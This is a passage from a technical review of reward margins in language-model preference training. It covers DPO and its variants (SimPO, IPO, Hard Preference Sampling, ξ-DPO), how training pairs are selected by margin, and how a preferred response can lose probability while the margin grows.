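The DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, logs "rewards/margins", the scaled DPO margin averaged over a batch of pairs. The example pair would contribute 0.6 to that average. The trainer also logs "rewards/accuracies", the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin. Both metrics measure change from the reference model. A rise in either one on training pairs does not show that the trained model now gives the preferred responses higher probability than the rejected ones, or that an external reward model would score the trained model's own answers higher.

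A report of a margin should at least name the reward, give its formula, including β and any length correction, and describe the pairs. It should also include the ranking accuracy and a measure of spread. For example, a report might read, "On 2,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the mean DPO margin (β = 0.1, scaled, summed over tokens, no length correction) against the second-ranked response was 0.6. The median was 0.2, and 64% of the margins were positive."

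## Losses that widen the margin and losses that limit it

The ordinary pairwise loss falls whenever the margin on a training pair grows, so widening margins takes no special design. Anyone who claims that a new loss maximises the margin should show what it adds. Many newer losses subtract a target margin, which strengthens the push towards wide margins. Others aim for a finite margin, beyond which they stop widening it or begin to narrow it.

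### What the ordinary logistic loss already does

Suppose a reward function is linear in fixed features and orders every training pair correctly. Doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this case, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

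If two preference pairs have feature differences (preferred minus dispreferred) of (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the weight vector has length 1, equal weights of 0.71 give margins of 0.71 and 1.41. Weights of 0.89 and 0.45 give both pairs a margin of 0.89, which is the highest the smaller margin can be. Gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weight vector towards this second direction.

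The proof requires a linear predictor without a constant term, data that some set of weights can order perfectly, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, and a small fixed learning rate. Pairwise reward losses meet the first condition if the reward is linear, because any constant cancels in the difference between two rewards. After k steps, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/k, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log k. Halving the distance reached at step 1,000 would therefore take until step 1,000,000.

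In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved a related result that does not depend on the training algorithm. They add a penalty on the size of the weights and let it shrink towards zero. The direction of the best weights then maximises the smallest margin if the loss C vanishes quickly enough, meaning that for any small ε, the ratio C(M(1 − ε)) / C(M) grows without limit as the margin M grows. The logistic loss meets this condition because it falls like exp(−M), but a loss of 1/M and a squared loss do not.

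They extended the theorem to choices among several classes, using a loss with the same form as the top-choice loss. As the penalty approaches zero, the solution maximises the smallest gap between the right class and any wrong one. Each class has its own weights in their setting, but the argument also applies to a single linear reward function that scores every response. The unweighted top-choice loss therefore already favours a wide gap between the preferred response and the hardest dispreferred one.

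Neither theorem exactly describes how a language model is trained. An implicit reward is not linear in the network's weights, and developers usually stop after a few passes through the data. They also tend to use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, and Soudry and colleagues warn that this changes the direction that training tends towards. Rosset and colleagues leave open whether maximum-margin solutions predict best, and note that statistical intuition supports keeping some penalty.

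### The margin theorems for Hard Preference Sampling

Zou and colleagues support their margin claim with two theorems about limits. Theorem 2 lets γ, the constant that concentrates the loss on hard dispreferred responses, go to infinity. The loss for a prompt then approaches

log( 1 + (n − 1) exp(−M) )

where M is the reward of the preferred response minus the highest reward among the dispreferred ones. Theorem 3 then lets n go to infinity. The 1 becomes negligible, the loss is approximately ln(n − 1) − M, and minimising it maximises M.

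The second approximation is close to the exact loss at a realistic margin. With 100 responses and a scaled margin of 0.27, the average that Zou and colleagues report after multiplying by β, the exact loss is 4.34 and the approximation is 4.32.

For a single prompt, however, every loss that falls as M grows has the same minimiser, including ordinary pairwise DPO on the preferred response and its hardest rival. Hard Preference Sampling (HPS) therefore shares the property described in Theorem 3 with DPO, the method it is supposed to improve on.

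With several prompts, the limiting loss maximises the average of M, which can shrink the smallest margins. In the example with two pairs, it leads to weights of 0.45 and 0.89 and margins of 0.45 and 1.79. The average margin is 1.12, compared with 0.89 for the maximum-margin solution, but the smallest margin is half as large.

The theorems also require bounded rewards. The implicit reward has no lower bound, because it goes to minus infinity as a response's probability goes to zero. Without a bound, ln(n − 1) − M can decrease without limit and no maximum margin exists. With a bound of α₀, the maximum margin is 2α₀, and the ordinary pairwise loss on the same pair also reaches its minimum at that margin.

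A more serious problem is that HPS weights responses by estimated rewards that stay fixed during training, while the proof of Theorem 2 treats these estimates as the trained model's own rewards. Suppose the estimates rank three responses 1, 2, 3, but the model currently gives them implicit rewards of 2, 0 and 1.5. As γ grows, HPS puts all its weight on response 2, and its loss approaches 0.24. The loss in the theorem would be 0.79, because it uses response 3, the dispreferred response that the model currently rates highest and that most needs to become less likely. The theorem holds only when the estimates and the model's rewards agree on which dispreferred response is hardest.

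In the experiments, Zou and colleagues also kept γ far from infinite, raising it from −5 to 5 and updating it after every fifth of training. A negative γ favours the easiest dispreferred responses. With the reward weights of 4, 2 and 1 used earlier, γ = −5 gives response 3 about 97% of the weight. If the five values of γ were evenly spaced, HPS favoured hard responses only in the last two stages. Starting with easy examples may well help, but the theorems do not cover such a schedule.

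### The target margin inside Hard Preference Sampling

When the HPS loss uses one sampled response and keeps the factor n − 1, it is pairwise DPO with a target margin of ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 responses. This target changes a pair's gradient weight from σ(−M) to σ(4.6 − M), where M is the pair's reward margin. At the start of training, when M is zero, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.99.

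The weight falls back to 0.50 only when the scaled margin reaches 4.6. With β = 0.1, that is an unscaled margin of 46, or odds about 10²⁰ times those of the reference model. The average unscaled margin after training was 2.7, so the weight on a typical pair stayed close to its maximum throughout training.

Zou and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt on HH-RLHF. The first two columns after n follow from the formula, and the last two give the measured unscaled margins.

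| Responses (n) | Target, ln(n − 1) | HPS starting weight | HPS margin | Pairwise DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.166 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.822 | 0.227 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 1.645 | 0.279 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 2.723 | 0.349 |

The target could explain part of the gap between the two methods. It roughly doubles the gradient for n = 100, so plain gradient descent might produce a margin about twice as wide. The measured margin is almost eight times as wide, though this ratio is unreliable because the DPO margin is close to zero. Zou and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels a change in the overall size of the gradients. With AdamW, the target would matter mainly because pairs that already have a wide margin keep contributing to the gradient. A pair with an unscaled margin of 20 has a weight of 0.12 under pairwise DPO and 0.93 under HPS with n = 100.

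The target is a weaker explanation for the margin's growth with n. Between 50 and 100 responses, the starting weight hardly changes, but the margin grows by two thirds. The larger pool of responses probably matters more, since the pairwise DPO margin also doubles between n = 5 and n = 100, even though DPO has no target.

The training pairs also differ. When a prompt has several dispreferred responses, the pairwise baseline trains on the best and the worst. The paper uses the second-ranked response to calculate its reported margin, and the later stages of HPS train on responses of about that rank. HPS may therefore do better partly because its training pairs resemble those used to measure the margin.

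None of the runs can distinguish between these explanations. It is also unclear from the paper whether the target was present, because its final formula can be read without the factor n − 1, which would make HPS pairwise DPO on differently chosen pairs. A test could train four models with 100 responses per prompt, one for each combination of target (4.6 or none) and dispreferred responses (hard or uniformly random). Each run would take about 64 hours of training, so the experiment would be feasible.

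A separate test of β makes the result harder to interpret. All the runs in this table used HPS or pairwise DPO on HH-RLHF.

| β | HPS margin | Pairwise DPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.723 | 0.349 |
| 0.25 | −0.146 | −0.206 |
| 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.239 |
| 0.75 | −0.242 | −0.264 |
| 1 | −0.316 | −0.308 |

The large advantage appears only at β = 0.1. If nearly all pairs stayed far below the target, the HPS loss would be almost linear in the margin. Changing β would then mostly rescale the gradients, and AdamW largely cancels such rescaling, so the margin should have changed little. The sharp drop suggests that margins varied widely between pairs or that results varied between runs. The paper does not report the spread across runs for these margins.

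Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran the closest available test of a constant target in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with DPO plus a target of 1, using six random seeds. Ordinary DPO ordered 71.15% of test pairs correctly, and DPO with the target ordered 71.18% correctly. An external reward model scored the answers from DPO with the target higher in 54.9% of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, both versions had a length-controlled win rate of 11.74%. A target of 1 therefore made little difference, but they did not test one as large as 4.6.

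### Fixed targets

SimPO uses a fixed target on purpose. If M is its length-averaged margin and t is the target, the loss is

−log σ( M − t )

The loss is meant to make the preferred response's reward exceed the rejected one's by at least t, but it enforces neither a minimum nor a maximum margin. At a margin of t, the gradient weight is 0.50, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

A target also changes what the model learns from conflicting judgements. When two thirds of judges prefer response A to response B, the true Bradley-Terry margin is 0.69. The loss is lowest at a margin of 1.20 with a target of 1, and at a margin of 4.6 with a target of 4.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 4.6 means a 99% chance that a judge prefers A, far above the actual two thirds, and more data would not correct this. A developer may accept that in exchange for better answers, but should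 no longer read the implicit rewards as estimates of how often people prefer a response.

The right size of t depends on β. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO and measured its win rate with GPT-4 as judge. They used β = 2 on pairs with small initial reward gaps and β = 10 on pairs with large ones.

| Target | Small gaps, β = 2 | Large gaps, β = 10 |
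|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 46.9% | 30.7% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 31.5% |

With β = 2, a margin of 6 requires a difference of 3 in average log probability per token, so tokens in the preferred response must on average be about 20 times as likely as tokens in the dispreferred one. With β = 10, they need to be only about 1.8 times as likely. Fan and colleagues add that responses with a small gap often share many tokens, which makes a wide separation harder to reach. The two columns differ in both β and the data, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the collapse.

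### Targets that differ between pairs

A single target treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Offset DPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, gives each pair its own target:

−log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − tᵢ )

The target tᵢ comes from the scores that a reward model gives the two responses, so a clearer preference has to produce a wider margin. Chittepu and colleagues tested this by using the difference between UltraFeedback's scores as the target. The resulting model won 61.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the model trained with the fixed target of 1 won 54.9%. The judge, UltraRM, had itself been trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour methods that use those scores. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller than its uncertainty.

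Reliable scores are not always available. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the model's current margin between C and D becomes the target for the margin between A and B:

−log σ( M(A, B) − M(C, D) )

Training treats the second margin as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Unbounded targets made the loss explode, so the method also limits them to a fixed range and computes them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

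The way preferences were paired for comparison affected test accuracy and answer quality differently. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, and the model's answers beat ordinary DPO's 57.8% of the time. Pairing preferences at random left accuracy at 71% but raised the win rate to 62.4% and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 11.7% to 14.2%. The balanced version got better at ordering close pairs but worse at ordering clear ones.

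Sun and colleagues calculate each target from the margin the model currently gives the pair. They choose the targets to minimise the average of

−log σ( Mᵢ − tᵢ )

plus a penalty that keeps the targets from becoming too unequal. The first term pulls every target down, most strongly where the margin is narrow, so ambiguous pairs end up with lower targets than clear ones. Added to SimPO, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.1% to 39.0%. The average improvement across the benchmarks was 4.4%.

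Sun and colleagues treat a narrow margin as a sign that the label may be wrong, whereas Zou and colleagues, in their case for HPS, treat a rejected response close to the preferred one as an especially useful example. Both can be right about different pairs, because a narrow margin alone is not enough to tell whether the judge made a mistake or the model has yet to learn something.

A method called Reward Margin Optimization adds a separate term to the DPO loss instead of shifting the margin inside it. In Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, the extra term is

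λ × σ( (median margin − M) / α )

where λ and α are positive constants and M is the difference in total log probability, without a reference model. The term is larger for pairs below the median, but its gradient is strongest at the median and fades for pairs far below it. It therefore does little for the pairs the model gets most wrong.

Ru and colleagues justify wider margins with evidence that reinforcement learning works better when a reward model's scores vary more. It is unclear whether that evidence applies to DPO, which has no separate reinforcement learning stage. Their full method raised length-controlled win rates by 3.4% on average, but it also filters the data and rearranges the training batches, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the extra loss term.

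### Losses with a finite goal

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed goal. If h is the unscaled DPO margin, the loss is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, IPO targets an unscaled margin of 5, or 0.5 after scaling, and penalises a margin above the target as much as one equally far below it. The target is finite because the logistic loss on a pair with only one label keeps falling as the margin widens, however strong the intended KL penalty. The table below gives the scaled margin that minimises each loss when β = 0.1.

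| Loss | A preferred two thirds of the time | A always preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | No finite minimum |
| DPO, target of 1 | 1.20 | No finite minimum |
| DPO, target of 4.6 | 4.60 | No finite minimum |
| IPO | 0.17 | 0.50 |

IPO's positive goal for the margin applies only to training pairs. When Zou and colleagues trained a model with pairwise IPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, its reported average margin was −23.

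Fan and colleagues keep the squared distance but change the margin and remove most of the penalty for exceeding the goal. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the average log probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Their ratio margin is

(a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

The ratio margin always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both rewards by β leaves it unchanged. The loss is the squared shortfall from a target ξ, with almost no gradient once the margin exceeds ξ. The value of ξ comes from the initial distribution of ratio margins. It is the 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 99.9th for data with large gaps. This removes the need to search for β and a target together.

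A ratio is easier to compare between datasets, but it doesn't show the absolute difference. Average log probabilities of −0.01 and −0.02 give a ratio margin of one third, the same as −1 and −2, although the first pair of responses is almost equally likely per token.

When Fan and colleagues restored the full penalty for margins above the goal, the length-controlled win rate of their Llama model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. Penalizing wide margins clearly harmed this method, but it is not always so damaging. IPO also penalizes them and scored 40.6% with the same model and data.

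The next table gives more of their AlpacaEval 2 results, again as length-controlled win rates. The two Llama columns use the same starting model, but a stronger reward model selected the training pairs for the second.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, better labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 51.9% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
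| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1% | 57.5% | 33.2% | 75.4% |

IPO did worse than DPO in three of the four settings, so a finite target can hurt performance when the labels are fairly reliable. SimPO and ξ-DPO did better than DPO in all four, but both also drop the reference model and average over tokens, so the table does not show that their targets caused the gain. For Llama, better labels improved DPO by 11.7 percentage points. Replacing DPO with ξ-DPO on the same data added 5.6 to 6.9 points.

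## Choosing training pairs by their margin

In the last comparison, better labels raised DPO's score by more than a better loss did. A developer can also improve the data by training on only some of the pairs, often chosen by their margin. Wide-margin pairs usually have the right label, while narrow-margin pairs may teach distinctions that the model has not yet learned. One published method keeps the 10% of pairs with the widest margins and another keeps the 10% with the lowest, and both often match or beat training on the full dataset.

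### Clean labels or informative pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges mislabel wide-margin pairs less often, but an almost certain outcome provides little information. To see how the two effects balance, suppose the reward is one known feature of a response multiplied by an unknown weight w. If the true w is 1, the margin d equals the difference in the feature, and one comparison provides d²σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) of Fisher information about w.

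| Margin | Chance that the judge picks the worse response | Information about w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.17 |

The information about the weight w peaks at a margin of about 2.4. Information about a single isolated pair's margin is highest when that margin is zero, but here all pairs share w, and comparing two responses with nearly the same feature gives little information about it. In this simple case, the best pairs have a moderately wide margin even if the judges make no errors beyond those in the Bradley-Terry model.

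Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, extend this reasoning to many parameters. They prove that the shortfall of a DPO policy is at most a constant times

trace(I Σ⁻¹) / N

where N is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix Σ averages the squared feature differences of the chosen pairs, and I measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Near-duplicate responses add almost nothing to Σ. A lower bound of the same form holds for any method, so the formula is a sound basis for comparing ways to choose pairs. It has no penalty for very wide margins, however, because the proof assumes bounded rewards and absorbs the factor σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) into the constants.

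In one test, Han and colleagues chose half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. The method works without knowing which response in a pair was preferred, so a developer can use it before paying for labels.

### Four selection rules

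Four studies from 2025 choose pairs after a person or a reward model has compared the responses. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) selects pairs with a wide external margin and a narrow implicit one. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues) selects pairs with wide margins of both kinds. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin) keeps the pairs with the lowest implicit margins. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues) samples many responses to each prompt and builds one pair from them. The table gives gains in percentage points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

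| Study | Models trained | Data | Share kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B | Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | 40% of pairs | 2.5 and 6.2 over random pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base and instruct | Two versions of UltraFeedback | 10% of pairs | 4.9 to 10.1 over random pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | 10% of pairs | 0.9 to 1.3 over random pairs |
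| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, base and instruct | Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | 2 of 200 responses | About 3 over the best and worst of five (Llama instruct) |

These shares measure a reduction in training but not in the number of judgements, because every pair already had a label. The developers also had to run at least one more model over the whole dataset to score the pairs.

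### Wide external margin, narrow implicit margin

Huang and colleagues score each pair by

|external margin| − |implicit margin|

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the two margins are equal, so their difference estimates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. The absolute values guard against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, this pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

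Because DPO margins start at zero, Huang and colleagues use SimPO's length-averaged log probabilities instead. The constant β then balances the two terms of the combined score and needs tuning. In their main test, selecting pairs only by the widest external margin or only by the narrowest implicit margin beat random selection, and the combined score beat both. Part of the dispute over wide and narrow pairs therefore arises because the two sides are measuring different margins.

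Their convergence theorem uses an idealised version of the score, which is the distance between the model's implicit margin and the true reward margin. If every training step uses the pair with the largest distance, reducing the error by a given factor takes less than half the expected number of steps under random sampling. The theorem assumes a separate parameter for each response to each prompt and a loss that contains the true preference probabilities. The practical method, by contrast, uses an imperfect reward model and scores the pairs only once, before training. The theorem is also about training steps, not labels, so it does not show that the method needs half as much data.

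### The worst response is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues scored 200 responses per prompt with an external reward model and marked seven positions among the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below the mean. They trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairs of positions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the experiment was repeated with 400 responses per prompt, again as length-controlled win rates.

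| Dispreferred response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

The table shows a broad plateau, although Xiao and colleagues describe placing the dispreferred response two standard deviations below the mean as crucial. When the highest-scoring response is the preferred one, moving the dispreferred response up to the mean lowers the score by less than one point. The larger drops occur at the extremes, and very close pairs do worst, which is a reason to avoid a large γ in Hard Preference Sampling.

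When developers have few responses to choose from, the paper recommends using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the dispreferred one. If scores are normally distributed, this response is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the plateau.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best answers. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Their mathematical explanation is weak because it puts external rewards into the DPO loss, which contains only implicit rewards. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often obviously broken, so the model can reject it without learning much about quality.

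### Wide and narrow pairs on the same data

Deng and colleagues compared training pairs with wide, narrow and negative margins. A margin is negative when the scorer gives the higher score to the response labelled as worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pairs selected | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
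|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margin | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Widest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins wide | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
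| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with a margin near zero gave worse results than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with negative margins gave far worse results. A wide margin from one source was also unreliable, since the pairs with the widest implicit margins improved results on HH-RLHF but worsened them on the Reddit summaries.

The combined method converts each margin into a probability that the label is right. If the two probabilities are p and q, the combined value is

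pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a low score from either source lowers a pair's rank. This helps because the two margins correlate only weakly on these datasets.

The poor results for negative margins conflict with the method of Qi and colleagues, which ranks pairs by their signed implicit margin and selects the lowest first. They argue that a pair's gradient weight, σ(−M), falls as its margin M grows, so pairs with small margins give the strongest training signal. They make this argument only for margins of zero or more and call negative margins undesirable, yet their method selects pairs with negative margins first. In the earlier comparison of implicit and external reward models, implicit rewards misordered about 35% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs. If the implicit rewards used for this ranking had a similar error rate, the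 10% of pairs selected would all have negative margins.

The gradient argument has another gap. The weight depends on the margins of the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues calculate the margins with a different model that has already finished preference training.

The measured gains are small. On UltraFeedback, the selected pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, compared with 17.5% for random pairs and 18.4% for the full data. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point gain over random pairs. That gain is probably real because it appeared on all four datasets, but it is much smaller than the differences in the table.

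### Why the studies disagree

One likely reason is that the implicit margins came from different kinds of models. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset they were filtering, so a negative margin suggests that a label contradicts the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so a negative margin may only mean that the preferences in that data were different. Neither study swapped the models to test this.

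The starting model matters as well. Deng and colleagues also scored each response by how much the prompt helps to predict it, then selected pairs whose two scores were similar. The next table compares training Llama 3 8B on 6,000 of these pairs with training it on 6,000 others. The table's second dataset contains answers sampled from the instruct model itself.

| Pairs selected | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, sampled answers | Instruct, sampled answers |
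|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Close pairs | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Widest external margin | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Both margins wide | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |

Close pairs gave the base model little or no advantage over random ones, but they helped the instruct model about as much as pairs with a wide external margin. A model that already follows instructions well may be better able to learn from small differences.

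Label noise cannot fully explain why narrow pairs fail, though it is the usual explanation. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used programming problems, where tests can check the labels. Every preferred program was a verified solution, and every rejected one failed at least one test. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and within each size they changed only the source of the failed programs.

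Students trained with failed programs from smaller models did better than students trained with their own failures in all 18 configurations. For the 14-billion-parameter student, switching to failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%. Cai and colleagues then chose among failures from the same model with the same test pass rate and similar lengths. Failures to which the reference model assigned lower probability gave better results, by up to 1.3 points.

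They suggest that a near miss offers too little contrast. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the central step wrong, while one that returns zero when all the numbers are negative is wrong only in a detail, so pairing it with a correct program teaches only that detail. But the contrast can also be too great, since using random text as the dispreferred response added little beyond further training on the correct programs. Reward margins during training did not predict which source of failures would work best, so margin is at most a rough guide even when the labels are clean.

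### The quality of the preferred response

A wide margin often comes with a better preferred response, which could be the real cause of the gain. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make this case. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt come independently from the distributions π⁺ and π⁻. The DPO loss is then lowest when

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

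If β is 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, the trained policy reproduces π⁺, so it cannot be better than the preferred responses.

In their experiments, better preferred responses improved the results even when the quality gap stayed the same, while changing the dispreferred responses had little effect. The formula does not imply this difference, because π⁺ and π⁻ have equal and opposite effects in it. Pan and colleagues argue that changes in π⁻ matter little where π⁺ is already small, among responses that nobody would prefer. The results of Xiao and colleagues fit this explanation. Dispreferred responses between the mean and two standard deviations below it worked about equally well, but one close to the preferred response cut the win rate by 20 points.

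A model can learn from the gap between two responses even when the preferred one is no better than what it can already write. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematical reasoning. Training it to imitate the answers of a weaker 7-billion-parameter model made it worse. But DPO training that preferred those answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model helped about as much as DPO on verified answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

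In another test, Lee and colleagues found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in judged reasoning quality could match or beat training on all 16,500. Such gains are not guaranteed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports one case where training a stronger student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter version lowered the student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

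Raising the minimum rating gap between paired responses is a poor way to get better preferred responses. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising it from 1 to 5 cut the dataset from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The wider gap came mostly from worse dispreferred responses, whose average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for preferred responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0.

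### A rule for choosing pairs

A developer with a reliable reward model should sample many responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response can serve as the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the dispreferred one. The developer should then drop any pair that a second scorer ranks the other way. If more pairs remain than the training budget allows, it is best to keep those that have a wide external margin but whose responses the starting model barely distinguishes.

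The evidence for this rule comes mostly from chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback prompts and judged by other language models. When tests verify the labels, the second scorer is unnecessary, but near misses may still be poor training examples. When human labels are the main cost, Han and colleagues' method is more suitable because it chooses pairs before anyone labels them. A developer who mainly wants to rank close responses correctly should keep more narrow pairs, since Chittepu and colleagues got their highest test accuracy by representing weak and strong preferences equally.

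No single cutoff works for every dataset, because reward models use different scales and datasets have different spreads of margins. A percentile cutoff transfers between datasets more easily than a fixed margin, but it also needs testing. The developer should compare training on the selected pairs with training on a random subset of the same size and on the full dataset. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on the full dataset for both the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, so beating the full dataset does not show that a selection rule works.

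## When the margin grows but the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO training often lowers the rewards of both the preferred and the dispreferred response. The argument that wide margins make a model safer assumes that the preferred response's reward stays fixed while the other falls. Suppose a model gives each of the two responses a probability of 20%, and training lowers the preferred response to 10% and the dispreferred one to 1%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the unscaled DPO margin has risen from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.3, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 60% to 89%.

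| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | Unscaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| Both fall | 10% | 1% | 89% | 2.3 |
| Preferred rises | 40% | 4% | 56% | 2.3 |

With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 in both cases. The loss does not depend on whether the other responses are safe.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if they mean the opposite.

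### How one training step can lower both probabilities

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. To a first approximation, it changes the following quantities in proportion to the expressions on the right:

- Preferred log probability: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻
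- Dispreferred log probability: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²
- Margin: |g⁺ − g⁻|²

The last expression is never negative, so the step cannot shrink the margin. But the preferred response becomes less likely if g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the preferred log probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one by 3, so the margin grows by 2.

The preferred response can become less likely while the margin grows only if the dispreferred response's gradient, g⁻, is longer than the preferred response's gradient, g⁺. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same condition: the preferred response is sure to gain probability when g⁺ is longer, and may lose it otherwise.

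Razin and colleagues explain which responses gain probability instead. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training then moves the hidden vector up this scale, which raises the score of "Yes" most. If "No" starts at 60% and the other two at 20% each, moving the hidden vector up by one unit changes the probabilities to 28% for "No", 3% for "Never" and 69% for "Yes".

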